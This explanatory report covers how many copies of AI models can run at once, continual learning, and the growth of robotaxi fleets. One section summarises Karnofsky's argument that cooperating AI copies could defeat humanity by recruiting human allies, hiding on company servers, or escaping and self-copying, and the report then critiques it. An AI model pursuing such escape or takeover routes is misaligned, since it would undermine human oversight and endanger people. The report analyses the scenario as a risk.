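The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel based an argument on this difficulty in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Patel had spent more than 100 hours trying to get language models to help produce his show, with tasks such as rewriting transcripts and choosing clips. They did a passable job, but he couldn't coach them to improve as he could an employee. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving written notes to the next, a method that wouldn't teach anyone to play, however good the notes became.

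Patel thinks people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements. A model that can't do this is less useful than you would expect from its test scores. Models can now keep very long notes, which might help. Patel expected written summaries to work in software engineering, where much of the relevant knowledge is already text, but to lose too much in most other fields.

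Patel also gives the main reply to his own argument. If a model could learn on the job, copies working throughout the economy could combine their experience. He thought such a system might quickly become superintelligent even if researchers didn't improve the underlying methods any further.

π0.7 offers a small example of skills passing from one model to another. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence announced π\*0.6, a method for improving its models through practice on real tasks. It produced separate specialists in jobs such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. The company then added recordings of the specialists at work to the training data for π0.7. The new model performed about as well as each specialist, and got through laundry and boxes faster. What each specialist had gained from practice was now in a single file. But making espresso is much the same in every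 café, while the place where the cups are kept is not.

The value of Patel's reply depends on how much of what a copy learns at one site is useful at others. Suppose a job takes L hours to learn at each of N sites, and a share s of that learning applies everywhere. If every site trains a new person from the beginning, the total is N × L hours. Copies have to learn the shared part only once:

total hours = s × L + N × (1 − s) × L

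Suppose learning a job takes 200 hours at each of 1,000 sites. People would need 200,000 hours in total. Copies of an AI system that share what they learn would need 60,140 hours if 70 percent of the learning is common to all sites, and 10,190 hours if 95 percent is. If s is the shared fraction, the saving can't exceed a factor of 1/(1 − s) however many sites there are. That limit is about 3.3 in the first case and 20 in the second. The shared fraction is probably high in a restaurant chain with identical kitchens and low in the accounts department of an old family firm. Employers may also refuse to let what a copy learns about their business reach a competitor.

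### Learning on the job in late 2026

Researchers call acquiring new skills one after another without losing the old ones continual learning. By late 2026 developers had several partial versions of it. GEN-1.5 can pick up a task from one demonstration, but its weights don't change, so someone has to supply the demonstration again in a later session. A memory system that Physical Intelligence announced in March lets a robot keep track of a task for more than ten minutes, which is far from remembering months in a job.

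Other methods, including the one in *SOP*, do change the weights. 华尔街见闻 reports that Generalist has cut the number of weight adjustments needed for a new task from hundreds to tens. But people still have to correct the robots' mistakes, choose the new data and test the result, which is much more help than an employee needs to learn a job by doing it.

Working machines also produce many poor attempts, and a model trained to imitate those attempts can get worse. To address this, the developers of π0.7 graded recordings of laundry folding for speed and quality, then trained models on the best 30, 50 or 80 percent, or on all of them. Only some of the models received the grades as part of their input. Those models kept improving as the amount of data grew, even though its average quality fell, while adding the poorer recordings could reduce the performance of the others. A fleet can therefore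 learn from its poor attempts, but only if a person or another program grades them.

### What arrives with the copy

The file contains the ability to recognize objects, follow instructions and do the tasks its developer trained it for on similar machines. Another robot of the same design needs little more than calibration. On a different body or an unfamiliar task, π0.7's results suggest that a robot would start with a success rate of 60 to 80 percent. Improving on that takes local demonstrations and practice. In the quickest cases companies have reported, this took from half an hour for a new arm to several days for a single industrial task. Knowledge of a particular building, its customers and its exceptions has to come from the site, although the first machine there can pass much of it on to the second.

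## How many copies of one model could run at once?

Robots need bodies, but copies that work in data centers don't, so their number depends mainly on chips:

copies = available compute ÷ compute that one copy uses

A data center's computing capacity and the computing power each copy needs are both measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. A FLOP is one addition or multiplication. If a data center can do 10^18 FLOP per second and each copy uses 10^14, then 10,000 copies can run there at once.

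The amount of compute available depends partly on who has the weights. A developer that keeps them secret can run copies only on chips it owns or rents. Epoch AI concludes that the five leading developers with the most AI compute probably get less than half of the world's total. An open model, whose weights anyone can download, could therefore in principle run on far more chips than any one of those companies controls.

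### What one copy uses

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the chips do about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight in use, a multiplication and an addition. Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, uses only 32 billion of them for each token, so a token requires about 64 billion FLOP. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) treats 35 tokens per second as roughly the slowest speed users find acceptable. Writing at that speed requires about 2.2 trillion FLOP per second.

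NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips, is rated at 720,000 trillion FLOP per second. By the formula, it should run about 320,000 copies. Epoch's more detailed calculation puts its output at 400,000 tokens per second, enough for only about 11,000 copies. Most of the difference arises because Epoch assumes the model reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, and the chips have to process all of them. In practice, the chips also reach only about 65 percent of their rated calculating speed and 30 percent of their rated speed for moving data.

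Before a rack can generate the next token, it has to read the model's weights from memory. Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 GB, and reading them takes a little under a millisecond at the memory's rated speed. One reading serves every session waiting for a token, so the few dozen chips that hold a set of weights can run thousands of copies. Once the rack is busy, its total output hardly changes, so an operator who wants each copy to work twice as fast has to run about half as many.

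Forecasters therefore have to state both the number of copies and their speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that at the end of 2027 one leading company would run about a million copies at 50 times human speed, using 6 percent of its compute. If halving the speed doubles the number of copies that can run, the same chips could run about 50 million copies at human speed.

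Each copy also needs some memory of its own. The model stores intermediate results for all the text in a session, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the text again for every new token. With Kimi K2.6, a session of 8,000 tokens needs about 280 MB of cache, and one of 128,000 tokens needs about 4.5 GB. The chips read the whole cache each time they write a token, so longer sessions take up more memory and more of the bandwidth for reading it.

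At the end of 2025, there were 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, with roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch estimated how many tokens per second they could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. Dividing that total by 35 tokens per second for each copy gives the number of copies.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Total output per second | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion tokens | About 570 million |
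| 25,000 | 6 billion tokens | About 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million tokens | About 14 million |

The same chips can run 40 times as many copies on short requests as on long ones. This matters because more and more of the work comes from agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools and reading the results. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, while people used 1.4 trillion. Agents mostly reread text they have already processed, and the demand for cache to hold the processed text is worsening a shortage of memory chips.

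### An early forecast from training compute

Holden Karnofsky made one of the best-known early calculations in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. His figures came from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much compute a human-level AI system might need. Karnofsky imagined that, around 2036, one training run produces a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. He assumed that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that each copy then uses 10^14 FLOP per second:

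10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds ≈ 317 million years

The compute used for training could therefore run about 317 million copies for a year each. The number that could run at once depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the same chips could run all of those copies at once. Doing the same training in three months would take four times as much computing power, which could run nearly 1.3 billion copies.

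The result depends heavily on the two inputs. Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run one copy is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and replacing only that figure would cut the total to 32 million. However, he chose both inputs to fit an early arrival of human-level AI, and he notes that using Cotra's central assumptions throughout would raise the total.

Three hundred million copies would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware, or they could look for ways to run more copies on the same chips. Either could take their number into the billions.

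Karnofsky argues that AI systems with ordinary human abilities could defeat humanity, in the sense of killing, enslaving or confining everyone, because they could come to outnumber people and control more resources. Many earlier arguments about the danger of AI relied on machines far more intelligent than people. He assumes for the sake of argument that the systems want to defeat humanity and that they work together, and leaves why they would to later essays.

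One objection is that people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but expects that a large population of them would find human allies to rent property and computers for them, or would hide their activity on a company's own machines. He also cites these allies in answering the objection that software has no body, and adds that the AIs could operate robots and military equipment remotely. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who attack civilization using only the internet.

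Karnofsky also argues that spreading AI across many companies and governments wouldn't protect people if the AIs on all sides cooperated against them, even if no single system could overpower the rest. He expects some warning signs, but points out that civil wars and revolutions have them too and can still break out quickly. He doesn't think keeping the number of copies low would be safe either. In a situation that Carl Shulman describes as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a single system that escaped and got access to enough servers could start copying itself.

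The calculation supports Karnofsky's claim about numbers much better than his claim about defeat. Three hundred million copies would pose the threat he describes only if a large share of them acted together. If rival companies' systems oppose one another, or if most copies keep doing what their users ask, the total is little help in predicting who would win. His reply about the balance of power assumes that the copies would cooperate, which a critic would dispute.

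### OpenAI's digital workers in 2025

Later estimates are based on existing chips and the amount of text that models produce. In October 2025 Epoch AI asked how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on tasks that its model GPT-5 could already do. It estimated that OpenAI's computing power for running models was equal to that of 480,000 H100s, NVIDIA chips often used as a unit of computing power. That is enough for about 10^25 FLOP a day, or roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day at 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token.

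An estimate from usage figures was similar. ChatGPT was probably sending around 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens. Epoch added a quarter for customers who connect their own software to the model, bringing the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

Estimating how many workers those tokens equal is harder, and Epoch tried two methods. One used the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or around 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to about 80 million workers. The other used tests by the research organization METR, in which GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, a day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output would equal 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch's combined estimate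 was 7 million, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 400,000 to about 300 million.

Some earlier estimates divided compute by the processing speed of a human brain, which gives a much lower number. If a brain does 10^15 FLOP per second, OpenAI's chips matched the processing speed of about 100,000 brains. Nobody knows the brain's speed with any precision, and a model may need far more or far less calculation than a person for the same task.

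### The world's chips through 2027

A year later, Epoch estimated how many agents the whole world's new chips could run. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, explain that the calculation starts with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, because its supply limits how many of those chips manufacturers can make. Epoch took projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027 and worked out how many GB300s, or equivalent chips, they would be enough for. A GB300 has about 288 GB, so a million terabytes of memory would supply roughly 3.5 million chips. Multiplying the number of chips by the number of agents that each can run gives the total:

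agents = (memory shipped ÷ memory per chip) × agents per chip

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that about 30 to 170 million agents could run at once on leading models. The low end is for Claude Fable 5, the most demanding of the five models compared, at 30 to 60 million. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model.

A benchmark from June 2026 allows a rough check. It replays the work of real coding agents and counts how many a system can serve at acceptable speeds, according to Artificial Analysis' *All articles* page. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that each GB300 could run 57.5 agents at once. If Epoch used a similar figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million chips. With that many chips, the estimate for leading models would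 come to between one and five agents per chip.

The number of copies also depends on the type of chip. In the same benchmark, an H200, an older NVIDIA chip, could run only 1.4 of the same agents. Electricity is another limit. GB300 systems supported about 61,400 agents per megawatt, so 1.9 billion agents would need around 31 gigawatts, the output of about 30 large nuclear reactors.

Epoch then converts agents to full-time equivalents. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so an agent that never stops works as many hours as 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 employees. Stewart's range of 140 to 720 million full-time equivalents corresponds to 33 to 171 million agents, and 1.9 billion agents work as many hours as 8 billion employees. For comparison, Li and Bye put the number of knowledge workers in the United States at 100 million.

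These totals assume that every chip is installed and runs agents all the time. Li and Bye warn that data center construction could delay use of the hardware. Developers also need many chips for training and experiments. For their revenue estimate, Li and Bye assume that paying customers use only 20 percent of the compute. At that share, 7 to 34 million agents on leading models would be working for customers, and together they would work as many hours as about 28 to 144 million employees.

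The new figures can't show how much capacity has grown since the estimate of 7 million digital workers, because that estimate covered one company and measured work in tokens. The two methods can also give different results for a single agent. An agent that writes 35 tokens per second produces 3 million a day, which equals about 13 people at the speed of human thought, but between 0.4 and 4 people at the rate GPT-5 needed for METR's tasks. The factor of 4.2 avoids this problem because it compares only hours worked, but it doesn't include how much the agent gets done per hour.

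### How fast capacity is growing

Growth rates for AI hardware vary because they measure different things. The last column below shows the doubling time in months, calculated as 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g for a quantity that grows by a factor of g each year.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Total computing power of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
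| Capacity to run agents, latest year | 4.6 times | 5.4 months |
| Tokens that AI companies process, 2026 estimate | About 10 times | 3.6 months |

The rate for new sales comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and the rate for the total comes from its data on chip production. If sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, growth in the total should slow toward the same rate. *Compute Forecast* predicted in 2025 that the total would grow by a factor of 2.25 each year through 2027, but Epoch AI found that it tripled in 2025.

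Inference capacity, the capacity to run AI models, grew 4.6 times in one year, while computing power grew 2.6 times (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The 4.6 figure uses an index that Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* to count memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second. A chip with faster memory can serve more long sessions even if it calculates no faster, so the index is probably a better guide than computing power to how many agents can run. Epoch's estimate from May was lower, at 3.4 times a year for a model of fixed size.

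The compute that one copy needs is also falling. According to Stewart, the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has dropped by about 47 percent per quarter over the past three years, or 13-fold a year. Multiplying 13 by 4.6 to conclude that the number of equally skilled copies can grow about 60-fold a year would count better chips twice, because they explain part of the fall in cost. Prices also depend on how much profit companies take.

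### Training once and running many

More chips let a developer both train a better model and run more copies of it. Epoch AI bases its formula on this, making output proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute, T is training compute and c describes how well one can replace the other. If output is f(T, I), doubling inference compute doubles it, so f(T, I) = g(T) × I, where g(T) is the output per unit of inference compute. The trade-off between training and inference means that f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c) for any number x.

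Let x equal T. Training compute then becomes 1, and f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c). Since output is proportional to inference compute, this equals g(1) × I × T^c, and g(1) is just a fixed number. If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, the result is:

(2I) × (2T)^c = 2^(1+c) × I × T^c

Output quadruples if c = 1, grows 2.8-fold if c = 0.5, and only doubles if c = 0, because extra training then adds nothing.

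Developers already trade the compute used to train a model against the compute used to run it. In distillation, they use extra compute to train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, so that each answer takes less compute. They can also use less compute on training, then have the weaker model try a problem many times and use a check to pick out the best attempt.

Any single trade of this kind works only over a limited range, but Epoch shows that returns can still increase as long as training and inference compute grow together and the ratio between them stays within a certain range. The efficiency gains must end somewhere, though, because the formula would eventually imply that a model could produce a token with less than about one FLOP, which is impossible. For any given task, Epoch therefore expects the formula to hold only up to some amount of training, beyond which more training no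 longer helps.

Epoch also considers an economy in which AI systems make the chips they run on. Each time the stock of chips and the amount of training both double, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^c, so growth keeps accelerating. Epoch calls many of the assumptions unrealistic, including that chips never wear out. Chips are also the only equipment in this economy, whereas a real chip factory needs buildings, machines and materials that more copies of a model can't replace by themselves.

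### Dividing work among copies

The assumption that twice as many copies produce twice as much holds best when tasks are independent. A thousand copies can answer a thousand customers' letters without waiting for one another. In a large project, some steps depend on the results of earlier ones, and extra copies don't shorten that sequence.

Computer engineers describe this limit with Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and n copies divide the rest equally, the project goes faster by a factor of:

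1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n)

Suppose a project takes one worker 1,000 hours, 50 of which have to happen in sequence. With 1,000 copies working at the same speed, it takes about 51 hours. A million copies would still need 50 hours, so adding copies can never make the project go more than 20 times as fast.

Faster copies can get around part of this limit. Twenty copies that each work 50 times as fast as a person have the same total capacity as 1,000 at human speed, but they would finish the project in just under two hours. The extra speed shortens thinking and writing but not the time a copy spends waiting for a laboratory test, a delivery or a manager's decision.

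Copies of one model have an advantage over a team of strangers because they start with the same skills and can pass on complete notes. But unless they get different instructions or information, they are likely to try similar approaches and overlook the same things, so a hundred attempts at a hard problem may produce far fewer than a hundred separate ideas. A person or another copy also has to split up the work and combine the results, which takes longer as the group grows.

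Research on AI itself would run into all these limits. Epoch AI estimated that the leading AI companies had around 10,000 employees in 2025, not all of them researchers. Even a small part of the 7 million digital workers in its estimate would have greatly outnumbered them if moved into AI research. But experiments also need chips, so a company that uses more of its chips to run copies has fewer left for the experiments those copies design. Progress may therefore grow much more slowly than the number of copies.

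### Why hours are not jobs

An agent can work 168 hours a week and still be unable to do a particular job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reports that in November 2026 Epoch tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two most capable models on its general index.

Epoch is one research group, and other employers may have lower standards, but extra copies can't always make up for a missing skill. For example, if a model couldn't tell which of its findings mattered, ten copies would produce ten drafts with the same weakness, and a person would have to read them all.

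A job also consists of many different tasks. Suppose agents can do 30 of the 40 hours of work in a job, and a person does the other ten and spends five hours checking the agents' work. One person can then cover between two and three such jobs. If agents learned to do eight of the remaining ten hours and checking still took five, one person could cover nearly six. A small improvement in skill can therefore save more labor than a large increase in the number of agents, because adding agents doesn't reduce the hours that only a person can work.

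When agents can do a task well enough, their low price gives employers a strong reason to use them. In 2025 Epoch AI compared a software engineer's hour of debugging, at $50 to $100, with GPT-5 doing the same task for $1 to $10. The number of copies the chips can run is a separate question from how many firms will use agents to save money.

### Whether there will be enough demand

In May 2026, people worried that the world had too few chips. *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as the capacity to serve a model of fixed size. It gave the example of Meta, whose 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. That is about a million output tokens per employee per day, assuming 25 input tokens for every output token. At Apple, some software engineers could spend up to $300 a day on tokens.

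If every software engineer who used AI daily used it at those rates, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. With very long sessions, the 3.4 million chips in Epoch AI's calculation could supply only 500 million per second. Epoch expected prices for the largest models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Anthropic had already reduced quotas at busy times. These comparisons are uncertain because figures for total tokens don't show how large the models were or how much of the growth came from price cuts.

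By October, Li and Bye were asking whether there would be enough work for all the agents that the new chips could run. They estimate that selling 20 percent of the compute at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue has been growing fivefold a year, and at that rate it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Either demand will grow faster than it has so far, prices will fall, or many of the chips will go to other uses or stand idle.

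There could be a shortage one year and a glut the next, because chip orders and data centers take years to complete while demand can change in months. Falling prices also make the revenue estimate less reliable. If the cost of a given level of performance keeps dropping 13-fold a year and companies pass on the savings, they will have to sell 13 times as much of the same work each year to earn the same amount, unless customers switch to more capable models that cost more.

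## How fast have driverless car fleets grown?

Robotaxis, taxis with nobody at the wheel, are the largest test so far of copying trained software into machines on public roads. They test only part of the argument, because most adults can already drive and a beginner needs only tens of hours of practice. Copying the skill therefore saves a robotaxi company drivers' wages but not years of training. The record better shows how quickly a company can add working machines once the skill costs almost nothing to copy.

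### Waymo's growth

Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 1,500 cars in May 2025 and about 4,000 in October 2026.

| Date | Cars | Paid rides per week | US cities or metropolitan areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,500 | 250,000 | 4 |
| November 2025 | 2,500 | – | 5 |
| February 2026 | – | Over 400,000 | 6 |
| June 2026 | 3,500 | Over 500,000 | 11 |
| October 2026 | 4,000 | – | 15 |

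The June figures come from Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise*. The October fleet size comes from DiMauro (2026), *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. The October number of cities and the February figures come from Hong (2026), *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*.

The fleet grew by a factor of 2.67 in 17 months, so its doubling time was:

17 × ln 2 ÷ ln(4,000 ÷ 1,500) ≈ 12 months

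Growth slowed during that period. At the pace of the first six months, the fleet would have doubled in about 8 months. At the pace from November to June, doubling would have taken 14 months, and at the pace from June to October, 21. Waymo added about 170 cars a month in the first interval, 140 in the second and 125 in the third. This looks more like fairly steady factory output than a population of copies that keeps doubling.

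The counts are rounded, so the slowdown may be smaller or larger than it appears. Waymo's recall filings listed 3,067 vehicles in November 2025 and 3,871 in June 2026. These totals are higher, perhaps because they include cars still in testing, but they also imply a doubling time of about 21 months. Growth may have picked up again since October. Waymo had 577 cars registered in Texas in late May and 1,321 in mid-November, although some of the added cars may have come from other states or may not be carrying passengers yet.

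Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro. To reach that, it would have to add more than 1,100 a month, about nine times its monthly rate between June and October. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) also reports a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

Waymo's funding is one reason to take the plan seriously. Its *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) announced a $16 billion investment round in February, and the company borrowed another $5 billion in October. If a fully equipped car cost $100,000, the extra 16,000 cars would cost $1.6 billion. But the business still seems far from paying for its own growth. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $372 million. Not all of that loss is Waymo's,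 because the division includes other businesses.

### More cars than riders

Waymo's paid rides doubled between May 2025 and June 2026, while its fleet grew by a factor of 2.3. Rides per car therefore fell slightly, from about 24 a day to 20.

Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier. But that was only 8 percent above April's peak, and ridership in the third quarter as a whole was 3 percent lower than in the second. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, which probably reduced demand.

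The cars nevertheless drove 18 percent farther than in the second quarter. They had no rider aboard for 47.9 percent of those miles, up from 41.1 percent. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, moved cars around to prepare for new areas, or positioned them less efficiently while freeway service was returning. If the first explanation is right, building cars faster wouldn't have produced many more rides that quarter.

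### Operators in China

Axios reports that the research firm Autnmy AI ranked three Chinese companies, Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide, behind Waymo and ahead of Tesla. The ranking gives most weight to driverless operation, scale and revenue. The three Chinese companies are also expanding abroad through ride-hailing services such as Uber and Lyft.

Apollo Go was in 30 cities by October 2026, though some, including London and Hong Kong, were only test sites, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a report on Baidu's quarterly results. Its cars drove about 34 million autonomous kilometers in the third quarter, or 21 million miles, compared with Waymo's 33.3 million in California alone. Apollo Go would need about 1,300 cars to cover its total if each drove as far per day as Waymo's Californian cars do on average. Growth varied widely between cities. Orders for driverless rides in Shenzhen rose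 by about 170 percent in one quarter, and the Dubai fleet doubled.

Pony.ai told investors in November 2025 that it had 961 robotaxis and aimed to have more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. To reach that goal, its fleet would have to double about every eight months, faster than Waymo's grew over the past year and a half.

### Why Tesla had 42 robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxi fleet in Texas had 42 registered vehicles when the state published its first official count on May 28, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). Tesla has sold millions of cars that can receive new driving software over the air, so it could have had the world's largest robotaxi fleet within days if software were all that mattered.

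The software in customers' cars can steer, brake and change lanes, but the owner has to watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. In a robotaxi, nobody can do that, so the software has to either handle every situation or recognize that it can't and stop somewhere safe.

The same driving software can be good enough for a million supervised cars but not for a thousand driverless ones. Suppose it makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. An owner who drives 11,500 miles a year has to step in about once a year and may well consider the software nearly perfect. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving 170 miles a day, would make 17 of these mistakes a day with nobody at the wheel to correct them.

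Showing that serious mistakes are rare also takes a lot of driving. If a type of crash never happens in n miles, its true rate is probably below 3 ÷ n per mile. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reports that Tesla had reached one million miles without supervision by September 2026, compared with about 200 million for Waymo. A million miles without a fatal crash would show only that the rate is probably below one per 330,000 miles. Two hundred million would show that it is probably below one per 67 million, which is close to the American average of about one road death per 80 million miles. Supervised miles help find faults, but they are weaker evidence of safety because the human supervisor may have prevented crashes.

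Tesla's count has since risen quickly. It was 69 in June, according to Axios, and about 314 on September 1, according to 车圈内参's *特斯拉将Cybercab纳入Robotaxi运营体系，登记45辆* (2026). By November 17 it was 1,507, 186 more than Waymo's Texas total, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Just over half were Cybercabs, two-seat cars that Tesla designed as robotaxis, and the other 734 were Model Ys.

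Tesla registered 285 Cybercabs in Texas on Thanksgiving Day, bringing the number there to 1,107 (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). If the number of Model Ys hadn't changed, Tesla had about 1,840 Cybercabs and Model Ys in the state.

A registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. Texas lets Tesla keep its own list, and according to Hale, riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs. Riders can miss cars, so the working fleet may be larger. But the gap between registered and active cars has at times been very large. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* that only eight Tesla robotaxis were active in Austin over seven days in September.

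Distance driven is a better measure. According to Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, Tesla's robotaxis drove farther than Waymo's in Austin during one week in October, but Waymo's were still driving seven times as far each week nationally.

Tesla also expands its driverless service one city at a time, although its customers use the supervised software nationwide. IT之家 reports that in November its Model Ys in Dallas began running around the clock with nobody in the driver's seat. Austin was still the only city where the public could ride in a Cybercab.

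### What it takes to open a city

A robotaxi company usually goes through these steps, some of which overlap:

1. **Mapping.** People drive cars with cameras and laser scanners along the streets, and software turns the recordings into a detailed map of lanes, curbs, signs and traffic lights.
2. **Supervised testing.** The software drives while a specialist sits at the wheel, ready to take over. The company looks for anything its training data didn't cover well, such as an odd junction or a local driving habit.
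3. **Driverless testing.** The specialist gets out, and the passengers, if there are any, are usually employees.
4. **Limited service.** The company invites people from a waiting list, then opens the service to everyone. Freeways and airports often come later and need their own tests.

Waymo was about to start the first two steps in a German city when it announced its plans there in August 2026, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). In Dallas, it was already serving the public when it prepared to test without a driver on freeways, which Waymo's *From the road* (2026) calls the final step before taking passengers on those routes.

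A company also needs permission to operate. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars may drive themselves, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. Texas required much less until its new rules took effect in May 2026.

One regulatory decision can cover many cities. Hubbard reports that in mid-August the California commission approved Waymo's expansion to a total of 18 counties, including Sacramento and San Diego. The area covered by Waymo's reports grew from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298. The company planned to open service gradually, so the permitted area grew much faster than the number of places where people could get a ride.

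Each city also needs its own depots, where staff can charge, clean and repair the cars. Finding a site and getting a large enough electricity supply take time. For Dallas, Waymo chose the car rental company Avis Budget to do this work.

Remote staff are easier to share between cities. A car can stop and request help from a person over the network when its software is uncertain what to do. Waymo's Californian cars did this 161,824 times in the third quarter, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, according to Hubbard. The rate was the same in the previous quarter, so requests grew in proportion to distance driven. At that rate, 20,000 cars driving 170 miles a day would need help about 17,000 times a day. If each request took two minutes, that would be about 570 hours of work, or 70 people on eight-hour shifts. Waymo would need more people than that to cover busy periods and keep waits short, but probably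 far fewer people than cars.

### Did later cities open faster?

Waymo began testing around Phoenix in 2016 and opened its driverless service to the public there in October 2020. Those four years include much of the time Waymo spent developing the software. Los Angeles is a better guide to how long it takes to expand to later cities, because Waymo already had a working service when it announced its plans there.

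| Stage | Los Angeles | Dallas |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo announces the city | October 2022 | July 2025 |
| Driverless testing begins | Early 2023 | Late 2025 |
| First public riders | March 2024 | February 2026 |
| Open to everyone | November 2024 | August 2026 |
| Announcement to first riders | 17 months | 7 months |
| Announcement to open service | 25 months | 12 months |

Dallas took less than half as long. In both cities, driverless testing began around four or five months after the announcement, so most of the time saved came after that. An announcement is only a rough starting point, since test cars may already be on the streets by then.

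This is what you would expect if skill learned in one city carried over to the next. But Texas also required fewer approvals than California, and Waymo had more money in 2025 than in 2022. San Diego helps separate these explanations because it has the same state regulators as Los Angeles. Waymo announced service there in November 2025 and took its first public riders at the start of September 2026, about ten months later. That was seven months faster than Los Angeles, so lighter regulation in Texas can't be the whole explanation.

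Waymo might have opened in San Diego even sooner if it hadn't had to wait for a permit. *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) reported on August 21 that Waymo had received its final approval. Less than two weeks later, Waymo was gradually admitting riders in San Diego, Denver and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The cars and software must have been nearly ready when the approval came.

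Waymo can also open several cities at once. It took about five years to go from one city to five, and 11 months to go from five to 15. But it is behind its own plan from February, when it expected to expand to more than 20 additional cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo. By late October it had added nine in the United States, and another 15 were "up next", according to Hong.

Extending service around an existing city is much faster. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometers) across five cities in less than a week, according to Lambert (2026), *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. That was roughly five times its whole service area in Dallas the month before, based on Bloomberg estimates cited by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*. Waymo already had depots, staff and cars nearby, though it must have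 mapped and tested the new streets beforehand.

Getting the first driverless cars running in a new city seems to take most of a year, even with software that works elsewhere. After that, Waymo can add cars and streets about as fast as it can build the cars and complete the tests. Dallas had about 100 Waymo cars in early September, while the San Francisco area had more than 1,200.

### New software or new sensors

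Tesla says its recent models already have the cameras, computer, steering and brakes they need to drive themselves, and lack only good enough software. If it is right, an update could make millions of cars driverless within weeks of approval. But fewer cars may qualify than Tesla once promised. Elon Musk, its chief executive, conceded in January 2025 that cars with an older Tesla computer would need a new one to drive without supervision.

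Most other cars can't become driverless through a software update because they lack cameras or laser scanners covering every direction, a powerful enough computer, and backup systems for steering and braking. Adding this equipment to an old car would probably cost more than the car is worth, so it will mostly come in new vehicles.

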